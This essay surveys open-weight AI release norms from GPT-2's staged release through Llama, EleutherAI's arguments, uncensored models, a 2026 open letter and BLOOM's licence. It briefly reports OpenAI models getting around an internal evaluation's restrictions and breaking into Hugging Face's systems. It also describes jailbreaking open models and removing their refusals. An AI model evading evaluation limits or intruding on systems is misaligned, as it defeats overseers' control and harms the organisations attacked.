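# Release norms in the open-source AI community and how they compare with closed-laboratory practice

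## What release means and how its norms took shape, 2019 to 2023

An AI developer releases a model when it lets people outside its organisation use it, for example through a web page where visitors type questions or as files that anyone may copy and keep. Either way, the developer has to decide what to test first, what to document and what to hold back. Up to 2023, developers mostly made these decisions by custom. A release norm is one of these customs, a shared expectation about what a developer should do before, during and after making a model available.

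In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the legal scholar Crootof (2019) traced machine learning's custom of publishing to the field's early leaders, who wanted others to be able to check each advance and build on it. Three cases strained that custom between 2019 and 2023: OpenAI's text generator GPT-2, a bot trained on an abusive message board, and Meta's Llama models.

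### What holding the weights allows

A language model learns to predict the next word in a text, and it stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Developers usually measure a model's size by how many of these numbers, also called parameters, it has; the largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without asking the developer. They can also change it, and the cheapest way is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to give it a new style or remove an existing behavior.

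The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so people can use the model only through the developer's service or a partner's. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and training code. Open-source AI, in the strict sense, also requires the code and enough information about the data, and all of it must be free to use, study, modify and share. Companies often say "open source" when they mean only that the weights are downloadable.

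Publishing weights is irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log what people ask, slow down or cut off a user, filter the answers, and replace the model for everyone overnight. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer. Even if the developer deletes its download page, people who have copies can keep running them and pass them on. Crootof observed a similar asymmetry in research, which can still be published later if it is withheld now but cannot be reined in once it is published. She did not conclude that research should always be withheld. Nobody can foresee every misuse, so a strict rule of precaution would also block a great deal of useful work.

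A closed laboratory can launch a model, watch for abuse and correct its mistakes, whereas a developer of open weights has to do most of its learning before release.

### Six levels of access

There are several arrangements between a secret model and a public download. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted them into six levels, using systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022. (She had been first author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and had since moved to Hugging Face, a company whose site lets developers share models.)

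At the first level, fully closed, nobody outside the developer can use the system, and in extreme cases outsiders don't know it exists. DeepMind announced its language model Gopher but didn't release it, so the public saw only what the company chose to show. The second level is gradual or staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps and leaves time between them for testing. GPT-2 is the standard example.

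At the third level, hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and people reach it through a simple interface, as users of the image generator Midjourney do through the chat application Discord. At the fourth level, the developer offers an application programming interface (API) that lets other people's software query and sometimes fine-tune the model. OpenAI first released GPT-3 this way. An API lets researchers do more with the model than a chat window does, and the developer can still track use and cap its volume.

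At the fifth level, downloadable, the developer publishes the weights but withholds some other component, such as the training data. Solaiman's example is Meta's OPT-175B. At the sixth level, fully open, the developer publishes every component. EleutherAI, a decentralised collective with openness as a founding principle, released the model GPT-J this way, along with a dataset called the Pile.

The irreversible step falls between the fourth and fifth levels. Staged release fits the scale a little awkwardly because it describes a schedule more than a kind of access. GPT-2 began at the second level and, by Solaiman's own account, would now count as downloadable. She classified each system by how its developer first released it.

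Developers can also vet users, or gate access, at different levels of release by requiring an application for a hosted model, an API or a download. Solaiman judged gating an unreliable technical control for downloads, because an approved user can send the files to someone else, but she still considered it a useful barrier. In her account, openness makes audits and outside research easier but risk harder to control, and this trade-off applies at every level.

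### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. Considering it is more useful to a developer than asking whether a model could do harm, because nearly any capable model could. If ten comparable text generators are free to download, an eleventh adds little to what a spammer can already do, even though it can also write spam.

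Choosing the baseline is difficult because each release becomes part of what "already exists" when the next developer makes the comparison. A long series of releases can therefore look harmless one at a time and still add up to a large change. The term became common later, but OpenAI was already reasoning this way about GPT-2, and its numbers show how much the comparison depends on the baseline.

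### GPT-2 and staged release, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The company had trained the model only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the abuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published the smallest version of the model and withheld the weights of the larger versions, the dataset and the training code.

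OpenAI's announcement was more tentative than the argument that followed might suggest. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model, but said that withholding it would limit who could do so at first and give the field time to talk. It pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity, where researchers had long argued over what to publish.

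Many researchers were unimpressed. Some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to win attention, and others, as Crootof recorded, suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared. An open letter in the online magazine *The Gradient* asked the company to publish the model and compared it with Photoshop, which society had coped with because everyone knew it existed. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on the site of the teaching group fast.ai the day after the announcement, was milder. It argued for release mainly because the case for it had received little careful attention, and took no position on whether OpenAI had been wrong.

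The phrase "staged release" came later. In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a plan to publish the family of models in order of size, which MIT Technology Review reported as a revision of OpenAI's stance.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version (parameters) | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper and sampling code |
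| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a first tool for detecting machine text |
| August | 774 million | Report on the release, template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, stronger detection model |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI intended to use what people did with a smaller model as evidence about the next one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes what the company did between releases. Its staff monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation, talked to security experts, and gave four research groups early access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the generated text, the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, the University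 of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection.

Partners with early access could not pass the model on or use it commercially. They had to report every four weeks and show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, though OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The contract left the partner's liability unlimited and OpenAI's tightly limited, which suggests that OpenAI had more bargaining power. Negotiating each agreement took a lot of work, and Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they had found no standard form that would suit everybody.

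#### The copies

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model of the same type. Two student projects reached opposite conclusions about whether to release their models.

Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, built his own version of GPT-2 at the full 1.5 billion parameters and announced that he would publish it. In June, after talking with other researchers, he changed his mind. According to Crootof, he wanted to help establish responsible norms for release, and publishing would have undercut that aim. In an *Addendum* to his announcement, Leahy judged that his model wrote no better than the tiny version OpenAI had already published. However, he thought its faults were easy to fix and that someone could save a good deal of computing by starting from his weights. It is fair to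 call his decision largely symbolic, and he came close to doing so himself, but a release norm is unlikely to hold in hard cases if nobody follows it in easy ones.

Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University, by contrast, trained a full-size copy of GPT-2 for about $50,000 in rented computing and put the weights online in August, within days of the third stage of OpenAI's release. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's delay could protect people only if the model was hard to replicate, and they had just replicated it. They also wanted others to be able to build on a large pretrained model. When OpenAI published its largest version on 5 November, a model of that size had been public for more than two months.

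OpenAI did not really dispute the point. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and published the small version, secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because a motivated group could rebuild the larger versions.

#### What OpenAI reported at the end

OpenAI reported five findings at the end of the experiment. Readers found the text convincing. Extremists could adapt the model, as the Middlebury group showed when it fine-tuned versions on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings and obtained usable propaganda. Generated text was hard to detect, and OpenAI's best detector caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's output. Researchers had no agreed way to study bias. Finally, the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

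OpenAI had already explained in August that a deployed detector would probably need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy because of the volume of posts it would check. A detector that misjudged one human post in twenty would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human posts.

Cornell's readers scored the 355-million version at 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million version at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91. OpenAI gave the small gap between the last two as a reason for releasing the largest. The full model adds 0.19 points over the 774-million version but 0.84 over the 355-million version, more than four times as much. The smaller figure was the right one for judging marginal risk in November, since the 774-million version was already public, but OpenAI had itself released that version in August. Releasing in stages lowers the measured marginal risk of each later stage, which is a good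 reason to assess the whole sequence before starting it.

The absence of visible misuse is harder to interpret. OpenAI's staff had found some talk of abuse on public forums, mostly from people with little technical skill, but it had faded by May. They thought press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted it. They acknowledged that they could not see what governments or serious criminal groups were doing. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous. Nine months without visible abuse is consistent with either explanation, and there was no comparison case in which OpenAI published everything in February.

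#### Who followed

The norm spread for a few months. Hugging Face held back some of its own language models and published an account of how people might misuse its chatbot. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington initially withheld the large versions of GROVER, their generator of fake news articles. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, reasoning that models of that size were already public. Salesforce published its model CTRL with an analysis of its social effects.

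OpenAI also tried to develop shared norms from its own experience. In March 2019 it held a discussion with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and other organisations working on AI. In June the two began a project on publication norms, looking at staged release and at internal review before publication. Salesforce tried an early version of that process on CTRL. Solaiman and colleagues asked the wider field for a principled way of weighing benefit against harm, better arrangements for sharing models with outside testers, and channels for laboratories to tell each other about unpublished work. They made the last request because OpenAI had not known before February how close anyone else was to a similar model.

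Crootof warned that under any norm of this kind, a company can overstate a danger to justify keeping a secret for commercial reasons. She proposed that a laboratory that withholds a model should still describe what the model can do and explain why it is withholding it, so that outsiders can criticise a poor excuse.

The practice of withholding weights lasted. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and sold access through an API. Solaiman plotted releases over time and found that restricted access was more common after GPT-2 than before, especially for larger models from large companies. This does not show that GPT-2 caused the change. Large models need more safeguards and are also worth more money, so companies had both safety and commercial reasons to restrict access. Staged release leading to a public download worked less well. In 2022, Stability AI offered hosted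 access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

### GPT-4chan and the call for shared norms, 2022

The developers in the GPT-2 dispute were institutions, or students who took part in an institution's argument. In 2022 the question was how to respond to one person with a YouTube channel who was using someone else's open model.

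Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher who made videos about the field, fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on millions of posts from /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racist and extremist posts are routine. Academics had already published the posts as a dataset. The model, GPT-4chan, imitated the board's tone well. In June Kilcher used it to run a bot that posted and replied on /pol/. He did not tell users it was a bot, and most did not realise. He also put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to try or download, and the code on GitHub.

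Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the discussion on the model's page, which was unusual for a moderation decision. More than 300 people working in technology signed a public statement condemning the deployment.

Kilcher said in his defence that he wanted to see how such a model would behave in a real setting and to start a debate about its ethics, and he invited criticism. A stronger argument for releasing the weights is that they added little marginal risk. GPT-J and the dataset were already public and fine-tuning was routine, so anybody with some skill and rented hardware could have made the same model. Critics could answer that a ready-made model behind a web interface spares unskilled people that work, and Solaiman and colleagues had expected easy-to-use tools to help this group most.

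Neither argument excuses the bot, which wrote to real people who had not agreed to take part and did not know they were talking to a machine. Three years earlier, the Middlebury researchers had also fine-tuned a language model on extremist writing, but they did it to measure a threat, under a contract that forbade them to pass the model on. The signatories condemned the deployment, and a person could agree with them about that while thinking that Hugging Face should have left the file alone.

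The dispute therefore raised two possible norms. The first, that nobody should deploy a hateful bot among people who have not been told about it, won broad support and needed no new theory of release. The second was that a hosting site should refuse to distribute certain models. Hugging Face acted on the second norm in this case, but removing a page only stops new downloads from that page and does not affect copies people already have. No recognised body could have told Kilcher beforehand what the field expected of him.

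*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large models that others adapt to many tasks, proposed a neutral "staged release board". In an ordinary staged release, the developer picks the early testers, and a tester who publishes embarrassing results may worry about being left out next time. Under the proposal, the board would choose the testers, and outside auditors would examine the model before its general release. In 2022, researchers at Stanford University called for community norms on releasing foundation models.

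A release board would probably not have stopped GPT-4chan. The plan depends on a developer who controls a model, expects to publish more of it later and is willing to wait. Kilcher had a finished base model that EleutherAI had released to everyone, so there was no later stage for a board to supervise. A norm he had already absorbed might have worked better, which supports what the Stanford group wanted. But agreement came slowly. In 2023 Solaiman credited the Stanford call and the Partnership on AI's project with making room for discussion, but found that the field still had no standards body and no default forum for that discussion.

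### The Llama leak, 2023

Meta tried a compromise with its first Llama models, which it announced on 24 February 2023. It published the code for running them under an open-source licence. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta said it would consider applicants from universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories case by case. The licence for the weights ruled out commercial use. On Solaiman's scale this was a gated download, which she considered technically unreliable.

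Meta's restrictions on who could download the LLaMA weights lasted a week. On 3 March 2023, somebody uploaded the weights to BitTorrent, a system in which users copy files directly from each other, and posted the link on 4chan. The same day, someone proposed adding the link to the official instructions on Meta's code page. Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies on 6 March, and Hugging Face complied. Two weeks later, Meta filed a copyright complaint against a script on GitHub that fetched the weights from another site, and GitHub removed the script. Meta could not get the BitTorrent copies removed in the same way because no single company hosted them.

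Some commentators expected more sophisticated spam. Others were delighted, because the models were good and the smaller versions were fairly cheap to run. In Meta's own tests, the version with 13 billion parameters beat the far larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Researchers at a Stanford centre soon fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version into a model called Alpaca. They reported abilities comparable to those of a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 series, at modest cost.

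Meta had proposed a norm that a company could share weights with qualified researchers and nobody else. Hugging Face and GitHub respected Meta's ownership when it complained, but whoever leaked the file did not, and one leak was enough because copying can't be undone. Anyone with a link could copy Llama, whereas copying GPT-2 in 2019 had meant paying for a training run, so Meta faced a harder problem than OpenAI had.

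On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 in versions of up to 70 billion parameters, this time including models already tuned for conversation. The licence allowed many commercial uses and came with an acceptable use policy that forbade others. The BigScience research project had done something similar in 2022, when it published its BLOOM model under a behavioural-use licence, which lets people use and modify a model but bans listed uses. The leak weakened the case for gating, but Meta launched Llama 2 in partnership with Microsoft and opened it to business customers, so the release looks at least as much like a commercial plan as a response to the leak.

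Meta called Llama open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, disputed this because Llama's licence bans some uses and the definition doesn't allow such bans.

The new pattern of releasing weights to nearly everyone, with a list of forbidden uses, lasted much longer than the application form had. Meta followed it through Llama 4 in April 2025, the last release in the family, and a year later replaced Llama in its own chatbots with a model called Muse Spark. It is unclear how much the list restrained users. Solaiman had noted that such licences are hard to enforce on downloadable models, because the developer cannot see what people do with their copies, and going to court over the violations it does find takes time and money.

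## The case for open release as the default

Meta published Llama 2's weights but forbade some uses of them. Others in the open-source AI community start from the simpler rule that a developer should publish a model's weights unless whoever wants to withhold them can show a serious reason to do so.

They defend this rule with five arguments. The arguments rest on different facts, so one can fail while another stands.

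| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Many examiners | A developer misses some of its model's faults. Outsiders who hold the weights find more of them than outsiders who can only send questions. People fix the faults they learn about. | Publishing weights makes models safer. |
| Delay | Other groups can soon build a similar model. Some of them will publish it or misuse it. | Withholding a model deprives honest users and stops few dangerous ones. |
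| Research | Researchers can answer some safety questions only by looking inside large models. Dangerous future models will resemble present ones. | Developers should publish models now, while they are still fairly harmless. |
| Autonomy | People may use their own tools as they choose, and they answer for the results. A model on someone's own computer is such a tool. | The owner should decide what the model refuses to do. |
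| Concentration | Most people and businesses will come to need AI. If only closed models are good enough, a few companies will set everyone's terms. | Developers should publish models that can compete with the closed ones. |

### From free software to EleutherAI

In the 1980s some programmers began to insist that anyone should be free to read, change and pass on a program's source code. Much of the internet now runs on software shared this way. EleutherAI applied the same practice to language models. It began in July 2020 as a chat server where Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao gathered people who wanted to rebuild GPT-3 in the open.

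Leahy, the student who had decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2, favoured release this time. He told VentureBeat that convincing machine-made text would get cheaper whether or not his group published anything, and that publishing would at least let academics study the models.

Open-source programmers also argued that sharing code makes it safer, because strangers who can inspect a program will find faults its programmers missed. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, applied this argument to AI in a statement to a United States Senate forum, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*. One section is titled "Closed Models are not Safe: Their Dangers are Just Hidden". Biderman said that commercial safety filters were much better at making models look safe than at making them safe, and that companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who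 tested their limits. By contrast, anyone could search the training data of EleutherAI's models to check whether a model had learned a statement or made it up.

Her point about suspended accounts is strong. A company that can cut off an abusive user can also cut off a critic, while a developer that has published its weights can't stop either of them from using the model.

The comparison with software is weaker for repairs. A programmer who finds a flaw in software can point to the faulty lines, and users install the corrected version. Nobody can yet find most of a model's faults by inspecting its weights, so people find them mainly by running the model. The developer then has to retrain the model to correct them, and anyone who prefers the old version can keep it.

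The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* gives an example. Independent testers found that Chinese open-weight models were far easier than American ones to jailbreak, which means prompting a model into ignoring its safety training. Developers still choose the Chinese models, largely on price. Outsiders did find the weakness, but finding it didn't remove it. (A tester can also try to jailbreak a closed model through its API, so this kind of discovery doesn't always need the weights.)

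### EleutherAI's reasons for publishing

EleutherAI published three reasons for releasing its GPT-3-like model while still building it. The group described AI safety as one of the most important problems to work on, perhaps the most important. It was "quite certain" that release would do more good than harm because of the safety research it would allow.

EleutherAI's first reason for releasing large models was research. Some abilities appear only in large models, and researchers who study how a model works inside need the model itself. EleutherAI took seriously the possibility that the first AI powerful enough to transform society would be a larger model with the same design as GPT-3. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so the group thought there was time to study models of its size before more dangerous ones arrived.

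The record since then supports the claim that researchers would use the models. Biderman said that hundreds of researchers had worked with EleutherAI's first three models, and the group now counts more than 200 papers of its own. The research may not have required a public download, since a laboratory could give researchers private access to the weights, as Meta tried to do with the first Llama. Biderman answered that such access lasts only as long as the company wants. Google and several academics built Baldur, a model for formal mathematical reasoning, and the academics lost access to it when the project ended.

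Answering several of the questions Biderman listed, such as whether a particular person's writing went into a model, also requires the training data. Companies that publish only weights therefore can't use this part of the argument.

EleutherAI's second reason was that withholding would achieve little. It argued that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3's release was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed that building such a model was mostly a matter of money. "The only secret was that it was possible," the group wrote. It cited OpenAI's own estimate that it had a lead of six months at best, and named several well-funded organisations that were already acquiring the same capability.

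The third reason was that if determined people would get the technology anyway, society needed defences that worked against it, and hiding models gave only an appearance of security. EleutherAI called language models a "Photoshop for text", the comparison that critics of OpenAI had used in 2019.

The forecast was only partly right. OpenAI announced GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in mid-2020. EleutherAI's largest model, released in early 2022, had 20 billion. The general public could not download a model of GPT-3's size until BigScience published BLOOM in the summer of 2022, so withholding the weights delayed public access by about two years.

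EleutherAI could reply that the delay did not affect the people likely to do the most damage. It believed that the most dangerous 1 per cent of bad actors would cause more than 99 per cent of the damage and would have the means to build their own models, but it offered no data for this. If a large share of the harm comes from ordinary swindlers with little money or skill, withholding a model does keep it from many of the people who would misuse it.

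The delay is shorter now. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Mozilla, which supports open models, estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months. That lead is a small advantage to a company choosing a supplier, but it could give people valuable time to repair the security holes that a new model can find.

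The argument from delay also depends on someone else publishing. The Manhattan Institute describes Chinese laboratories as the default source of open weights and American companies as publishing irregularly. A handful of firms, or Beijing, could make the assumption false by deciding to stop publication. The baseline also moves, as it does with marginal risk, because each developer that publishes becomes one of the others whose releases the next developer can cite.

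EleutherAI argued only for publishing models similar to those that already existed. It wrote that it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

### Uncensored models and the owner's right to decide

Developers usually train chat models to decline certain requests. Some hobbyists and small companies remove these refusals from open-weight models and publish the results as "uncensored" versions. Unlike EleutherAI, they want weights for a reason that has little to do with research.

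Eric Hartford, who makes a well-known series of uncensored models called Dolphin, set out the argument in *Uncensored Models*. "My knife cuts what I want," he wrote, and he asked why a program running on his own computer should get to decide whether to answer him. He accepted that refusals suit a service open to the public, but he saw the use of a model on a private machine as a matter of ownership. He also argued that every culture and political group deserves a model that reflects its values, and that people need a model without built-in rules to add their own.

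Hartford's group, Quixi AI, lists among its values "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations", a play on the American constitutional right to bear arms. The description published with *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* says that users decide the model's alignment, meaning the values and limits it follows, and that they are responsible for what they produce with it, just as they are for what they do with a knife, a gun or a car.

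A milder version of the argument allows safeguards but puts them outside the model. Teknium and Quesnelle (2024), in *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, described a model that their company, Nous Research, had trained to follow instructions exactly and without moral judgement. They thought guardrails belonged in the larger system around a model. A bank or a school, for example, would filter what its own chatbot may discuss, and the model underneath would stay neutral. Biderman had told the senators something similar, that acceptable use depends on the context, which a developer can't know in advance.

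Some evidence supports this suspicion of developers' choices. Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern* relays an Associated Press report on a 2026 study by Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. The board asked ten commercial models for material criticising various leaders and governments. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the leader or government was restrictive, which gives users who want to criticise a dictator a legitimate complaint.

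Open weights don't prevent a model from refusing politically sensitive questions, though they let whoever runs the model correct this. China's DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but the models still refuse such questions, as noted in a Reboot magazine essay that argues all AI alignment is a form of censorship.

The knife comparison works less well when the tool helps its owner harm a stranger, who hasn't consented, than when the owner bears the consequences. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives some measure of how often this might happen. It examined public sites from January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face. It also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used such models, and classified 25 per cent of these, or about 410, as explicitly malicious.

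Both sides can use that figure. Three-quarters of the applications were not labeled openly malicious, so a ban would fall mostly on people whose projects show no open ill intent. But 410 openly malicious projects is a lot, and the count may miss serious criminals, who have good reason not to post their code in public. The count also doesn't measure how many people use the applications or how much harm they do. Still, it shows that "the owner decides" is not a complete rule, because the owner's decisions affect other people.

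Some people who run models at home care about other things more than refusals. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) sorted what people wrote on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for running models on one's own hardware. It recorded 94 instances that dealt with openness as a business strategy and 26 of the view that models should not be censored. One user observed that outsiders had built a set of useful tools around Meta's models, so Meta hadn't had to make them itself.

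### The July 2026 letter

By 2026 large companies were making the hobbyists' case to the American government. On 20 July the news site Axios reported that officials had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open models. According to PPC Land's summary of the report, earlier plans had failed because other officials feared that restrictions would stifle innovation. The mood had since changed, partly because of the success of Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

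Four days later a group of companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories claimed that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without paying for the best closed model for every task. They said that open weights also increase competition, and that customers who have their own copy of a model can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They wrote that "openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

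The letter's signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and changes are hard to trace or undo. But they argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. This argument holds if defenders gain at least as much as attackers from the same model, which the signatories assert without evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later, disputing this claim and denying that his company had ever sought a ban.

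The signatories asked the government to provide more computing power for researchers and start-ups, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defended distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and asked lawmakers to treat unlawful copying of closed models as a separate matter.

The list of names grew quickly, which is why press reports give different totals.

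- On 24 July the letter had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing.
- On 25 July Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) gave 32, and OpenAI was now among them.
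- By 27 July PPC Land counted 77, with Google and SpaceX.
- On 2 August Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave 235, with Amazon. He credited Microsoft with organising the letter.
- On 3 August Microsoft's updated copy of the letter reported more than 270. EleutherAI and Nous Research were on the list. Anthropic was not.

Many of the signatories stand to gain from open release. Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Fortune* that wider use of open models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon can host an open model for paying customers without having trained it. Firms that sell what people need to run a model generally benefit when the model is free.

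Closed laboratories have the opposite interest, since a crackdown on open weights would remove cheaper rivals. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that he thought many of the laboratories' safety worries were genuine, but that companies with so little protection from competition had a conflict of interest.

Commercial interest doesn't settle whether either side is right, and it doesn't reliably predict who signed. Constantin named OpenAI and Google among the three companies with most to gain from a crackdown, yet both signed within days. The letter opposes restrictions but doesn't commit signatories to publishing anything, so OpenAI could sign while keeping its best models closed. TechRadar called the text vague enough to read in several ways. The letter shows wide agreement that governments should not ban open weights, which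 is a narrower position than saying developers should publish by default.

### What revoking access achieves

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, defended the letter a week later in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026). He addressed the best-known objection to open weights, that nobody can withdraw them. He replied that a closed laboratory can revoke access only from its own customers, because that power comes from its service contract. The people Amodei fears "were never customers". They can choose from two million open models on Hugging Face, many of which run on a laptop, and the companies that publish the most capable ones are mostly beyond the US government's reach.

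This is a sharper form of the argument from delay, and it depends on the same fact. If an open model is about as good as the closed one, a criminal loses very little when his account is shut down. If only the closed model can do something dangerous, he has a reason to become a customer, and cutting him off matters. Mozilla estimates that this second situation lasts about four months after each advance.

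The claim that dangerous people were never customers is also too strong, because some users who distilled Anthropic's models on an industrial scale had accounts with the company. Anthropic bans such accounts when it catches them, though PPC Land reports that it often catches them late.

### Power in a few hands

Some supporters of open release worry most about who would control AI if nobody published good models. EleutherAI's mission includes the view that the employees of a handful of for-profit companies should not be the only people who decide the technology's future. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* adds that the state could interfere with people's access to information more easily if it had only a few suppliers to pressure.

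Ben Brooks made the fullest version of the argument in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He was responding to OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI had just released GPT-OSS, its first open language model in about five years, and had approved the release partly because the model was weaker than the company's closed ones. Meta had delayed its largest Llama model and suggested that it might keep future models private. Brooks saw an unspoken agreement forming, under which companies would openly release weaker models but keep the most advanced ones closed.

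He thought this would lead to "digital feudalism". Workers, small businesses and public agencies would have to automate their work with tools they could only rent from a few companies, whose promises about privacy and access they couldn't check. If they had the model weights, they could test a model for hidden faults, adapt it to their own field and keep their data in-house. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Llama.

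Brooks accepted that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one and may be impossible to withdraw, but he objected to restricting models on weak evidence. He thought regulators should consider how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how much confidence the estimate deserves. They should also consider protections outside the model, such as banks that block suspicious payments and suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons. In his view, even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages".

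That last claim was about the models of August 2025, and it looks much weaker now. Tom's Hardware reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A model that can do this could really help a criminal. But these models were closed, so the episode also supports the letter's point that keeping weights private does not make a model safe.

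It is also uncertain how far open weights would spread power. Brooks himself warned that if progress depends on scale, only a few rich firms will be able to build frontier models, and they may share them only for a time. Running such models is expensive too. The latest Kimi has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, so most people would have to rent it from a hosting company. They could choose among several hosts, though, and the Manhattan Institute observes that competition among them pushes the price towards the cost of the computing.

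Krikorian doubts that most of the power lies in the weights. According to Mozilla's figures, open models account for about a third of the world's AI work and about 4 per cent of the money. He thinks control is moving to the harness, the software around a model that determines what it can remember, access and do. If he is right, a company could publish its weights and still keep its customers locked in, and people who want to prevent a concentration of power would need open harnesses as well.

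EleutherAI had argued for publishing models similar to ones that already existed. Brooks also wanted openness at the frontier, where nobody yet knows what a model can do. He wrote that governments could, if necessary, require a frontier developer to have outsiders evaluate a model before release, share the findings with a government institute, and record how it weighed the foreseeable risks in deciding to publish.

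## The case for open release with conditions

In Brooks's view, a government could, if necessary, require a frontier developer to undergo outside evaluation before release. Other supporters of open models think some such check should be routine. They want weights to be public, but only after the developer has met conditions such as documenting the model, testing what an attacker could modify it to do, or attaching a licence that forbids harmful uses.

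Open release with conditions shifts the work from whoever wants to withhold a model to the developer who wants to publish it, though supporters disagree about how much the developer must do. BigScience asked users to accept a list of rules. OpenAI tried to make its own model dangerous and measured how far it succeeded. A research group in Brussels would keep some models from the public altogether.

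### BLOOM's charter and licence

More than 900 researchers from 50 countries took part in BigScience, the project that built BLOOM. They wrote an ethical charter to guide the project's other documents, including the licence. According to BigScience, participants contributed their own views, and specialists in applied ethics and law then revised the text. The project aimed for consensus, and any member had the right to object to one of the values. The charter promised open release that took account of the model's risks. Its drafters admitted that they could not predict every use, and left the detailed rules to the licence and the model card, which is published with a model and describes its uses, limits and test results.

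In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a BigScience member who posts as yjernite said the licence came out of several conversations among participants. The participants drew its restrictions from the model card, their own opinions, scientific evidence and the draft EU AI Act, according to an article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In its statement in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the project explains that it forbade uses because BLOOM might not be good enough at them or because they might be unethical or illegal.

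BigScience (2022) dated the licence 19 May and based it on Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that allows any use. Everyone receives a free, worldwide and permanent right to copy, change and share BLOOM. An attachment then forbids 13 uses, which fall into five groups:

- breaking any law
- harming people, by exploiting minors, spreading falsehoods or personal details to hurt someone, harassing or impersonating people, or preying on a vulnerable group
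- publishing text without disclosing that a machine wrote it
- judging people, by automating decisions about their legal rights, discriminating against them, or producing information for courts, police, immigration or asylum
- giving medical advice or interpreting medical results

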